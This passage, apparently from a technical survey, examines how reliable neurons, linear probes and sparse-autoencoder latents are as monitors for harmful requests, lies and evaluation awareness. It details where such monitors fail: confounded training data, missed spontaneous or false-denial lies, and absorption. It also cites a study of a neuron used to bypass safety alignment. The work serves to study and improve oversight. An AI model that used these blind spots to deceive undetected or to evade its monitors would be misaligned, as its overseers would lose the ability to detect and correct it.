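Some of the errors came from bad labels rather than unrelated concepts. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" fired about as strongly on "major" and "significant", so it may track the size of a change. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations and found at least six cases involving opposites. A "days of the week" neuron fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on some days that didn't follow "on". In most cases, though, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to its label but had a clear theme of its own, as one would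 expect from polysemanticity.

A threshold above zero might improve precision but increase misses. The experiment also can't establish a false-alarm rate, because the search began with text that activated the neuron and didn't count harmless text with zero activation.

### Measuring false alarms for each label

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) studied the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes. For each labelled neuron, they measured how many images without the labelled object activated it at four thresholds, each set as a share of the neuron's maximum activation. They used images from Google Images first and then from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes.

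| Label and image set | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet, Google Images | 33% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Buffet, ADE20K | 40% | 26% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Central reservation, Google Images | 85% | 58% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation, ADE20K | 45% | 34% | 15% | 3.8% |

With a threshold of zero, the central-reservation neuron fired on 96% of the images that showed a central reservation, but also on 85% of the Google images that didn't. Higher thresholds removed most of the false alarms, but Dalal and colleagues reported recall only for the lowest threshold, so we don't know how many targets the higher ones missed. False-alarm rates also differed between image sets. At the 20% threshold, the buffet neuron's rate was twice as high on ADE20K as on Google Images.

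The 12% for buffets is a false-alarm rate, but Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the share of detections that are wrong. That share would be much higher if buffets were rare.

### Neurons compared with latents

Sparse autoencoders appeal to researchers partly because their latents seem to have clearer meanings than neurons do. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of latents from the smallest of their three dictionaries with every neuron in the earlier layers of Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

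A neuron whose correlation with a latent is only 0.3 is a poor detector of that latent. If both are simply on or off, and rarely on, their correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. A neuron that fires every time the latent does would then have a precision of only about 9%. Real activations vary in strength, so a well-chosen threshold could do better.

Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the texts that activated a unit matched its description. Randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons. They did not compare recall, which they found harder to measure. The comparison also covers typical units, whereas an operator would choose the best neuron available for the target. A latent doesn't always fire when its concept is present, so a poor match with a latent isn't quite the same as a poor match with the concept.

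### The case for neurons in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report more favourable results for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning small parts of a network that can reproduce a given behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller. They also asked an instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Changing the activation of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

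A single neuron can have a large and understandable effect on an answer, but the experiments covered only questions of the relevant kind and didn't test what else activates the neuron. Other neurons in the same circuit would be poor detectors, judging by their automatic descriptions. One neuron in the group for "Dallas" responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes the answer "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

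In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The researchers counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its reading and output directions both nearly matched those of one neuron. In late layers of Gemma models, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

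This is compatible with the 82% figure from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues counted latents rather than activations, and neuron features are a minority of latents but fire very often. They also studied the residual stream in the middle of the model, while neuron features are common only in the later half.

A neuron fires about three times as often as the latent that copies it, and the latent fires mostly when the neuron's activation is high, so the latent behaves much like the neuron with a stricter threshold. This fits another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results. When they tested how easily one can recognise the texts that activate a unit, neurons did about as well as latents on their strongest activations, but much worse when the sample included weaker ones. A high threshold can therefore make a neuron a much cleaner detector. They also treat a neuron's positive and negative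 activations as two separate units with different meanings, so a monitor should use only one sign.

The same paper shows how AUROC can mislead. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron that best detected it, and the average AUROC was 0.988. But the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder latents it did in 76% of cases. An AUROC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of cases without the phrase score above a case with it. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 cases, about 1,200 cases without it score higher than the one that contains it.

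For broader targets, a single neuron can perform about as well as a dedicated classifier. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful prompts with 95% recall and 85% precision, compared with 83% recall and 95% precision for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Nearly half of the prompts in that benchmark are harmful, so precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer.

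*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence against attempts to bypass a model's safety training, chooses neurons more systematically. It records every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 200 exam questions. It keeps neurons whose average activation is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones by a statistically significant margin. With a million neurons, many would pass an ordinary significance test by chance, so it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of these false positives among the selected neurons to 5%.

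They then removed neurons that also respond to ordinary tasks, using the ratio

ρ = (exam average − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average).

A neuron that averages 0.1 on harmless prompts, 1.1 on harmful ones and 0.8 on exam questions has a ρ of 0.7, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it is excluded. Finally, they ranked the remaining neurons by AUROC and kept the top 1,000 or more.

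The 5% limit applies to wrongly selected neurons, not to false alarms. With 200 prompts of each kind, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation can be significant. If the activations are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.56. Good detectors are therefore found mainly by ranking the neurons. The filter for ordinary tasks can also miss polysemantic neurons because it uses averages. The exam questions come from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. If the subjects were equally common, a neuron that fires on virology questions as strongly as on harmful prompts, but on no other subject, would have a ρ of about 0.02.

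*Tripwire*'s own detector is a linear classifier on all the selected neurons, so its results aren't evidence about single neurons. An alarm from the detector triggers the model's learned refusal behaviour. With the smaller set of neurons, the four models refused between 0% and 2.5% of the harmless requests in a standard chat benchmark. The undefended models refused none, so these refusals presumably came from false alarms. The detector's false-alarm rate could be higher, since Zhao and colleagues counted only alarms that led to a recognisable refusal.

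### When a single neuron is a reasonable monitor

The best candidates for single-neuron detectors are neurons in middle or late layers that track a broad property of the text, such as its language. Rare phrases and narrow topics are poor targets, especially in early layers. A single neuron is also more suitable when the operator can set a high threshold because missing weak cases matters little or another monitor catches them.

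The developer should choose the neuron on one set of examples and test it on another. Zhao and colleagues count about a million neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. With only ten target texts and ten harmless ones, an average of about six neurons unrelated to the target would separate the two groups perfectly by chance.

To measure recall, the developer needs target texts collected without looking at the neuron's activations, including weak and unusual cases. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a large sample of the traffic that the monitor will run on. If the monitor raises no alarms on 3,000 random harmless conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 false alarms daily. Tests with opposites and similar sentence structures can find errors too rare to appear in such a sample.

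The developer should also read a random sample of alarms, including some just above the threshold. If the alarms cover several unrelated themes, the neuron is polysemantic at that threshold, whatever its label, and a linear probe on the same layer may do better. A developer with enough labelled examples to test the neuron properly can also train a full probe and compare the two.

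## What do trained linear probes respond to besides their target?

A linear probe responds to any feature that helped it separate the two groups of texts in its training data, even one unrelated to the target. Probes for harmful requests often respond to how a request is phrased, and probes for lies often respond to an instruction to lie. Many of these errors disappear when the developer trains the probe on better data, although they can look like interference between overlapping directions.

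### How training chooses a direction

The simplest way to train a probe is to take the difference between the average activations on the target texts and on the harmless texts. Any feature that is more common or stronger in one group therefore contributes to the probe's direction.

Suppose a developer's harmful examples are all commands, such as "Write a phishing email", and the harmless examples are all statements, such as "The library opens at nine". The probed layer stores "harmful" along (1, 0) with strength 1 and "command" along (0, 1) with strength 2. The average activation is (1, 2) for the harmful texts and (0, 0) for the harmless ones, so a probe that uses the difference between these averages has direction (1, 2). A threshold of 2.5 on the dot product with this direction separates the training texts, but it flags harmless commands, which score 4, and misses harmful statements, which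 score 1.

| Text | Activation | Probe (1, 2), threshold 2.5 | Probe (1, 0), threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (1, 2) | 5, correct alarm | 1, correct alarm |
| Harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0, correctly no alarm | 0, correctly no alarm |
| Harmless command | (0, 2) | 4, false alarm | 0, correctly no alarm |
| Harmful statement | (1, 0) | 1, miss | 1, correct alarm |

The last column shows the scores if the developer adds equal numbers of harmless commands and harmful statements. The averages become (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the new direction is (1, 0) and all four scores are correct.

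Logistic regression and least squares need fewer counterexamples than this, because they weight a cue only for what it adds to the other readings. If a probe could read the target exactly, the cue would add nothing, and a few harmless commands would be enough to remove its weight. But readings are usually noisy, so a cue that tends to accompany the target still improves the prediction.

Least squares makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Suppose the target and the cue each have variance 1, their correlation in the training data is r, and the reading of each contains independent noise of variance s². The weight on the cue, as a share of the weight on the target, is

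r s² / (1 + s² − r²).

| Correlation in the training data | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A linear probe gives little weight to a misleading cue until the cue's correlation with the target is high, and then the weight rises quickly. More noise also increases the weight. Interference from other features is one source of noise, so overlap between features can make a probe rely more on the cue, even if the cue's direction is perpendicular to the target's.

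Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar pattern in real models. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some in the training data to raise the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B got worse only once the correlation passed about 0.5. If each property is present in half the examples, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are present or both absent in 75% of examples, and 0.9 means 95%.

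The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the overlaps between their features did too. The decline therefore came from the probes' training data. But the sentences were artificial and varied in only four labelled ways, so probes could start to fail at a quite different point in ordinary text.

### Confounding and overlap

Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, which means the probe can't learn from the training data to distinguish the target from something that accompanies it. Confounding causes both errors in the commands example. Overlap doesn't contribute to them because the two directions are perpendicular.

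Overlap can cause errors even with perfect training data. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, a text with all three has the same activation as a text with none, so no set of labelled examples can train a probe to distinguish them.

Many errors require both overlap and a gap in the training data. The earlier "cat" probe failed on texts about cats and the law, which its training data lacked. Training on such texts could have found a tradeoff between the overlaps, or cancelled them all if the layer had a spare dimension. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a related point about sparse autoencoders: interference depends jointly on the angles between directions and how the features vary together in the data.

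Researchers don't always keep the causes separate. When other factors that co-occur in the dataset contaminate a learned direction, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as interference from superposition. But the same contamination occurs in the commands example, where the layer has as many dimensions as features.

A developer can distinguish the causes by retraining the same kind of probe on the same layer with plenty of balanced, correctly labelled examples. If the error disappears, the developer can fix it with data. If it remains, the cause may be overlap, but the model may also represent the property weakly or in a way that no linear probe can read.

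### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the last layer of seven models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On other datasets, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

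Changing the threshold would not have fixed all of these probes. At the threshold used, one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. It flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts, compared with 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench.

The probe may have learned to detect questions instead of harmful content, which would explain this result. Its harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of instructions, and its harmful ones came from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, so a probe that detects questions would miss almost all of them.

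Three further experiments support this kind of explanation. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same datasets. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore separate the datasets without understanding them, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words.

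The next experiment tested the probes on harmless prompts that had the same sentence structure as harmful ones. GPT-4o wrote them by replacing the harmful content of each original prompt, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. For Llama-3.1-8B on the AdvBench prompts, it fell from 79% to 4%.

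Individual words also trigger the probes. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

These experiments are good evidence that the probes responded to phrasing and vocabulary, but they don't rule out overlap in the model's representations. A model could store "kill a process" close to "kill a person", and then even a well-trained probe might confuse them. Training a new probe with many harmless uses of "kill" would be a fairer test of whether the layer distinguishes the two meanings.

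### Probes for lies

Lie detection is especially prone to confounding because researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie. The instruction then appears in most of the deceptive examples and none of the honest ones.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares a detector's performance on lies the model was instructed to tell with its performance on lies the model told without being told to. The AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. A pooled score would have hidden this failure, because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses were spontaneous. For instance, if the AUROC were 0.95 on instructed lies and 0.60 on spontaneous ones, the pooled AUROC would still be about 0.92.

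Deception probes can also raise alarms when a model's output contains false statements but isn't meant to deceive the user. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on sarcasm, requests for "wrong answers only", and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line, and often found high false-alarm rates.

Probes with narrower names may still detect much the same thing. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the scores of probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

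von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to find out which cues such probes use. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given as an ordinary assistant and half in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one version of the test, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play instruction, so that the instruction couldn't reveal which was which. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

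Some of this disagreement is about how to define lying. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when the statement fits a role the model is playing. A probe that classifies a role-played flat-earther's claims as honest fails their test, but it could be correct under another definition.

Their other three tests each reverse a cue that usually accompanies truth:

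- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Belief of the role.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

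Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best in the role-play data. A linear probe could therefore do much better on these models, and the older probes' training data probably caused many of their errors.

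Changing the kind of lie can reverse a probe's scores. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of deception by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, most probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, so a random lie usually scored lower than a random honest answer.

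Interference that varied randomly between texts would push the AUROC towards 0.5. A value far below 0.5 requires some property that accompanies lies in the training data and honest answers in the test data, or the reverse. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies under safety pressure are confounded with the model's tendency to refuse. A cautious denial may resemble the honest answers in the training data more than it resembles a fabrication.

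They also trained new probes on half of each test dataset and evaluated them on the other half. For comparison, they ran one of the original probes on the same activations, taken after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" At the deeper of two layers, the AUROC for false denials was 0.12 with the original probe and 0.95 with the new one. For wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, it was 0.44 with the original probe and 0.82 with the new one. On the other two datasets, where the model lied about itself or hid the user's gender, the new probes reached 1.00.

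The information was therefore available to a linear probe, but the new probes may have learned shortcuts of their own. A probe trained only on denials of dangerous knowledge could detect a turn of phrase that happens to accompany the false denials. More varied training data didn't reliably fix this, and the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best results on any test.

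### Related datasets and reworded statements

A probe can also lose accuracy when its new inputs are fairly similar to the old ones. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe responses to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two datasets used to study harmful requests. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had average AUROCs of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. When each probe was tested on the other dataset with the same model, the average was 0.783.

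They also trained probes to predict, after 128 tokens of a model's solution, whether its final answer to a maths problem would be correct. The AUROC was 0.779 on MATH, which supplied the training problems, and 0.630 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The probe may not be the only reason for the difference, because success may be harder to predict on GSM8K. The models solved about 91% of its problems, so failures were rare and perhaps unusual.

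A second type of probe helps interpret the drop. It used the angles between an example's activations and those of 300 reference examples, across all layers, instead of raw activations. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.753, so the models' activations contained more usable information than the standard probe had extracted. But the second probe used every layer, and its inputs weren't linear in the activations, so this result doesn't show that the original layer contained a better direction. The second probe also didn't help with unsafe responses, where it averaged 0.779.

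The experiments so far tested probes on inputs that differed from their training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They made true and false statements look less like ordinary text by adding typing errors, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. In total, they trained more than 2,000 probes across ten models.

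The probes still got worse. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 with the original wording and fell steadily as the statements became more surprising to the model. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of wording, so a shift between training and test data can't explain the decline. The models' representations of truth seem to have become less distinct.

Overlap may not be the cause of this decline. Small non-linear networks declined at about the same rate as linear probes, with slopes of −0.46 and −0.43. If linear interference were the main problem, we would expect the non-linear networks to decline more slowly, although they may have had too little data to learn to remove it. A simpler explanation is that the model is less certain whether an oddly worded statement is true. The result means that an error that persists after retraining isn't necessarily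 caused by overlap.

### How to tell the causes apart

The most informative test of what a probe responds to varies the target and the suspected cue independently. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real user's request. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format.

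Devbunova used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, casual test dialogues, casual user messages, and user messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. A probe trained in the usual way on the benchmark questions and casual user messages detected the format of the prompts. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as tests, but none of the casual test dialogues.

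Devbunova then trained a probe of the same type, on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using data from all four groups. The false-alarm rate on rewritten user messages fell to 7.2%, and recall on the casual test dialogues rose from 0% to 100%. The layer evidently contained a direction that could separate the groups, but the original probe could fit its training data without using it.

The improved probe may have learned to recognise its source datasets rather than testing itself. All the casual test dialogues came from one dataset, and the same datasets supplied both the training and evaluation examples. A stronger evaluation would hold out an entire source of test questions and an entire source of user messages from training.

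Controlled test sets can also contain accidental cues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts initially included answers that the rewriting model had filled in. The original probe's false-alarm rate was 55% to 70% with those answers present and about 94% after Devbunova removed them. A developer who hadn't inspected the prompts would have underestimated how often the probe raised false alarms.

An easier check uses *near-miss negatives*, harmless examples that share as much as possible with the target, such as "kill a Python process" for a violence probe or a translated lie for a deception probe. They can reveal what else a probe responds to, but a false alarm on one doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, the developer can add some near misses to the training data and test the new probe on others of the same kind. If the false alarms stop and the probe still catches harmful requests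 that use similar words, better training data was enough to fix the problem.

A developer can also break the probe's direction into parts by taking its inner product with the directions of other features. In the commands example, the probe (1, 2) has an inner product of 1 with "harmful" and 2 with "command", so it responds more strongly to the wrong feature.

These inner products combine overlap and confounding. If the "harmful" direction overlapped with "command", even a probe that read exactly along "harmful" would respond to commands. To separate the two effects, the developer needs clean estimates of both directions, which require texts that vary one feature and keep the other fixed. Those texts could also serve as balanced training data, so decomposing the probe's direction is mostly useful for finding which cues to balance.

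*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probe directions for a model's sense of being tested. Two directions built from different phrasings of the concept were far less aligned than two built from the same phrasing with separate halves of the examples. If all the directions had captured the same concept, changing the phrasing should have made little difference.

### Does the model have to use the direction?

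A probe can detect a property along a direction that has no effect on the model's output. To test for this, researchers change the activation along the direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of the person's name. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and let the model complete "was born in 19". If the model used the direction, its answer should have moved towards the other person's decade.

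The direction from ordinary least squares fitted the training data best, but intervening along it had almost no effect on the answer. The squared error between the model's predicted decade and the other person's was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, reduced this error to 7.1, and a direction that Emneby and colleagues trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 6.4. The ridge probe was 26 degrees from that direction, while the least-squares probe was almost perpendicular to it, at 85 degrees.

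The cause is how least squares treats directions along which the activations hardly vary. Once the activation is expressed in uncorrelated directions (its principal components), the probe's weight on each is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into a large weight.

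Some covariance arises by chance in any sample. Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and a direction is unrelated to the target. If the direction's standard deviation is 1, its weight will typically be about 0.011. If its standard deviation is 0.01, the weight will be about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, which worked best in the birth-year experiment, these weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.00009, respectively.

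The large weight is easy to overlook because the activation barely varies along that direction on the training texts. But suppose a new type of text shifts the activation by 0.5 along each of these two directions. Without the penalty, the score changes by about 0.006 from the shift along the direction with the larger spread and by about 0.56 from the shift along the one with the smaller spread. Because the probe has fitted noise, this could cause a false alarm even if the direction with the smaller spread doesn't overlap with the target's direction and didn't systematically accompany the target in the training texts.

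Testing on held-out examples can reveal this problem. On Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a known random process. On held-out sequences, least squares predicted the target about ten times as accurately as ridge, yet changing the activation along the least-squares directions had virtually no effect on the output.

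The least-squares probe would be the better monitor if the small transformer's inputs never changed, since an alarm only has to track its target. Under other conditions, the probe might stop tracking it. The probe relied on directions with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, and many models run in a 16-bit number format in which rounding alone can change an entry close to 1 by 0.002 or more. An operator should therefore check that a probe still tracks its target after small changes of this kind, whether or not it passes a causal test.

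Passing a causal test doesn't make a probe specific to its target either. A model's reply depends on whether the user has given a command, so changing the activation along the confounded direction (1, 2) would probably affect the reply, but the probe would still raise false alarms on harmless commands. Mueller and colleagues found that most sparse autoencoder latents responded to only one of the four properties in the study's sentences, but changing a latent often affected several properties of the model's output. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the directions that detected deception were not always the ones that controlled it.

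Causal tests matter more if the operator wants to use the same direction to change the model's behaviour, or to claim that the probe has found how the model makes a decision. For an alarm, passing them is one reason to expect that a direction will keep working, but tests on new kinds of input are more direct evidence. Emneby and colleagues studied probes that predict a number, while most monitors are classifiers, so their results don't establish that a classifier with ordinary regularisation has the same fault.

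### How much of the error comes from overlap?

Three of these studies allow a rough estimate because each includes a probe that failed on some kind of data and another probe trained on that kind of data. For AUROC results, the table shows the share of pairs in which a harmless case scores above a target case.

| Test | Error of the original probe | Error after training on suitable data | Share of error removed |
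|---|---|---|---|
| User messages in benchmark format (Devbunova), false alarms | 94.5% | 7.2% | 92% |
| False denials of dangerous knowledge (Moustafa and colleagues), misordered pairs | 88% | 5% | 94% |
| Deliberately wrong answers (Moustafa and colleagues), misordered pairs | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Unsafe responses, average of two datasets (Bakker and Louizos), misordered pairs | 21.7% | 7.5% | 66% |

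Unavoidable overlap explains at most about a third of the errors in these four tests, and less than a tenth in two of them. These figures are probably too high in one respect, because the remaining errors also include those caused by wrong labels, small training sets and properties the model represents poorly. Bakker and Louizos used only 600 training prompts per dataset, and few of the responses were unsafe.

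They could also be too low because a retrained probe may succeed by learning a new shortcut in the new dataset, while overlap might still prevent it from detecting the target more generally. The share that retraining removes also includes overlaps that the original probe could have cancelled if its data had contained the right features, so not all of that share can be attributed to confounding.

Artificial data should make it easier to separate errors caused by overlapping directions from errors caused by shortcuts in the training data, because the researcher knows every feature and direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld some combinations of features during training. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the withheld combinations, compared with about 97% for a non-linear decoder that knew the true directions. Training a linear probe on every combination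 would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from each cause.

No study has separated the causes of a monitor's false alarms on natural text. To do so, researchers would have to balance the likely cues in the training data, retrain the probe, and measure how much its direction overlaps with those of other features. If overlap causes the remaining false alarms, they should be most common on texts where the sum of the overlaps, each multiplied by its feature's strength, is large. Researchers could calculate this sum for each text in advance and test whether it predicts the errors.

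The existing tests would also have missed rare overlap errors. Bakker and Louizos tested each safety probe on 200 prompts, too few to detect a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The earlier calculation for random directions with 64 active features gave a rate of 3 in 100,000 readings. Confounding can cause most of the errors in a small research dataset even if overlap causes many of the false alarms in a well-trained monitor that runs on millions of conversations.

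## Does a dictionary feature fire when, and only when, its concept is present?

A dictionary feature often fails to fire when its concept is present, or fires when the concept is absent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, so their latents can't pick up the shortcuts in labelled data that mislead linear probes. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a few latents at a time, and it can sometimes do this better if a latent doesn't fire on some examples of its concept or also fires on a second concept. These errors can occur even when the model's own features don't overlap.

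### Absorption

Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", stored along perpendicular directions s and t, each with strength 1. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is s + t. If we ignore other features, the activation for any other S word is s.

If a dictionary has one latent for each feature, both latents fire on "short" with a score of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE can also rebuild the same activation with a single latent whose output direction lies halfway between s and t, with a score of only 1.41. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty on the total size of the scores is 29% lower with one latent. Training therefore favours the single latent, as long as the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". That latent can avoid firing by taking the dot product of the activation with s − t, which gives 1 for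 other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption*, because the narrow latent absorbs part of the broad latent's function. It requires a hierarchy in which the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. Otherwise the merged latent would sometimes add the broad feature where it was absent, making the reconstructed activation wrong.

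The researchers first produced absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made the second feature occur only together with the first, and the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The first feature was present in 25% of activations and the second in 5%, so the first latent missed a fifth of the activations that contained its feature, though it never fired when the feature was absent.

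Superposition did not cause this, since four features fit easily into 50 dimensions. The model stores "starts with S" and "short" along perpendicular directions, but training the dictionary gave the "starts with S" latent an overlap of −1 with "short" in the interference formula.

The "short" example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of its latents for Gemma-2-2B looks like a detector for words that start with S. The latent's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81. A latent with 100% precision and 10% recall would score only 0.18.

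This latent fires on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. A linear probe still classified "short" as an S word. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model became far worse at naming the first letter than when they did the same to any other latent. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the latent's output direction along the probe's direction. So the activation contained the information about the letter, but the dictionary had assigned it to the "short" latent.

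Lowering the threshold doesn't fix a miss of this kind, because a latent that reads along s − t gives "short" a score of zero, the same as a word with neither feature. An operator could add the "short" latent to the monitor, but other words may have absorbing latents too, and the operator can't tell which from the label "starts with S". Similarly, a "fraud" latent could fail to fire on insurance fraud because the dictionary has a separate latent for it.

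*Feature splitting* is less of a problem. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". An operator who reads both labels can monitor both latents.

To measure absorption, the researchers looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent was clearly responsible for the model's answer. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent still fires weakly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active latents per token.

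Absorption rates depend heavily on L0, the average number of active latents per token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports absorption rates for Top-K SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring latents on each token and set the rest to zero. With about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, absorption affected 22% to 32% of the words that the probe classified correctly. With an L0 of 160 or more, it affected at most 2.4%.

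### Hedging

A dictionary can also have too few latents to give each feature its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a latent then tends to mix its main feature with correlated ones. This mixing comes from training the dictionary to reduce the error in the rebuilt activation, not from the penalty on the scores.

In their simplest case, an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with the second in 10%. If the latent reads and writes along the first feature's direction, it reconstructs that feature perfectly but misses the second, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts 17 degrees towards the second feature, to about (0.96, 0.29), the average error falls to 0.07, because it recovers part of the second feature while getting the first only slightly wrong.

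This tilt doesn't harm a monitor if the second feature never occurs without the first, because the latent still fires only when the first is present. If the second feature sometimes occurs alone, the tilt can cause false alarms. Suppose a "phishing" latent has the direction (0.96, 0.29), where the first coordinate is for "phishing" and the second is for "email", and the threshold is 0.5. A harmless text about email, with an "email" strength of 2, scores 0.58 and raises an alarm.

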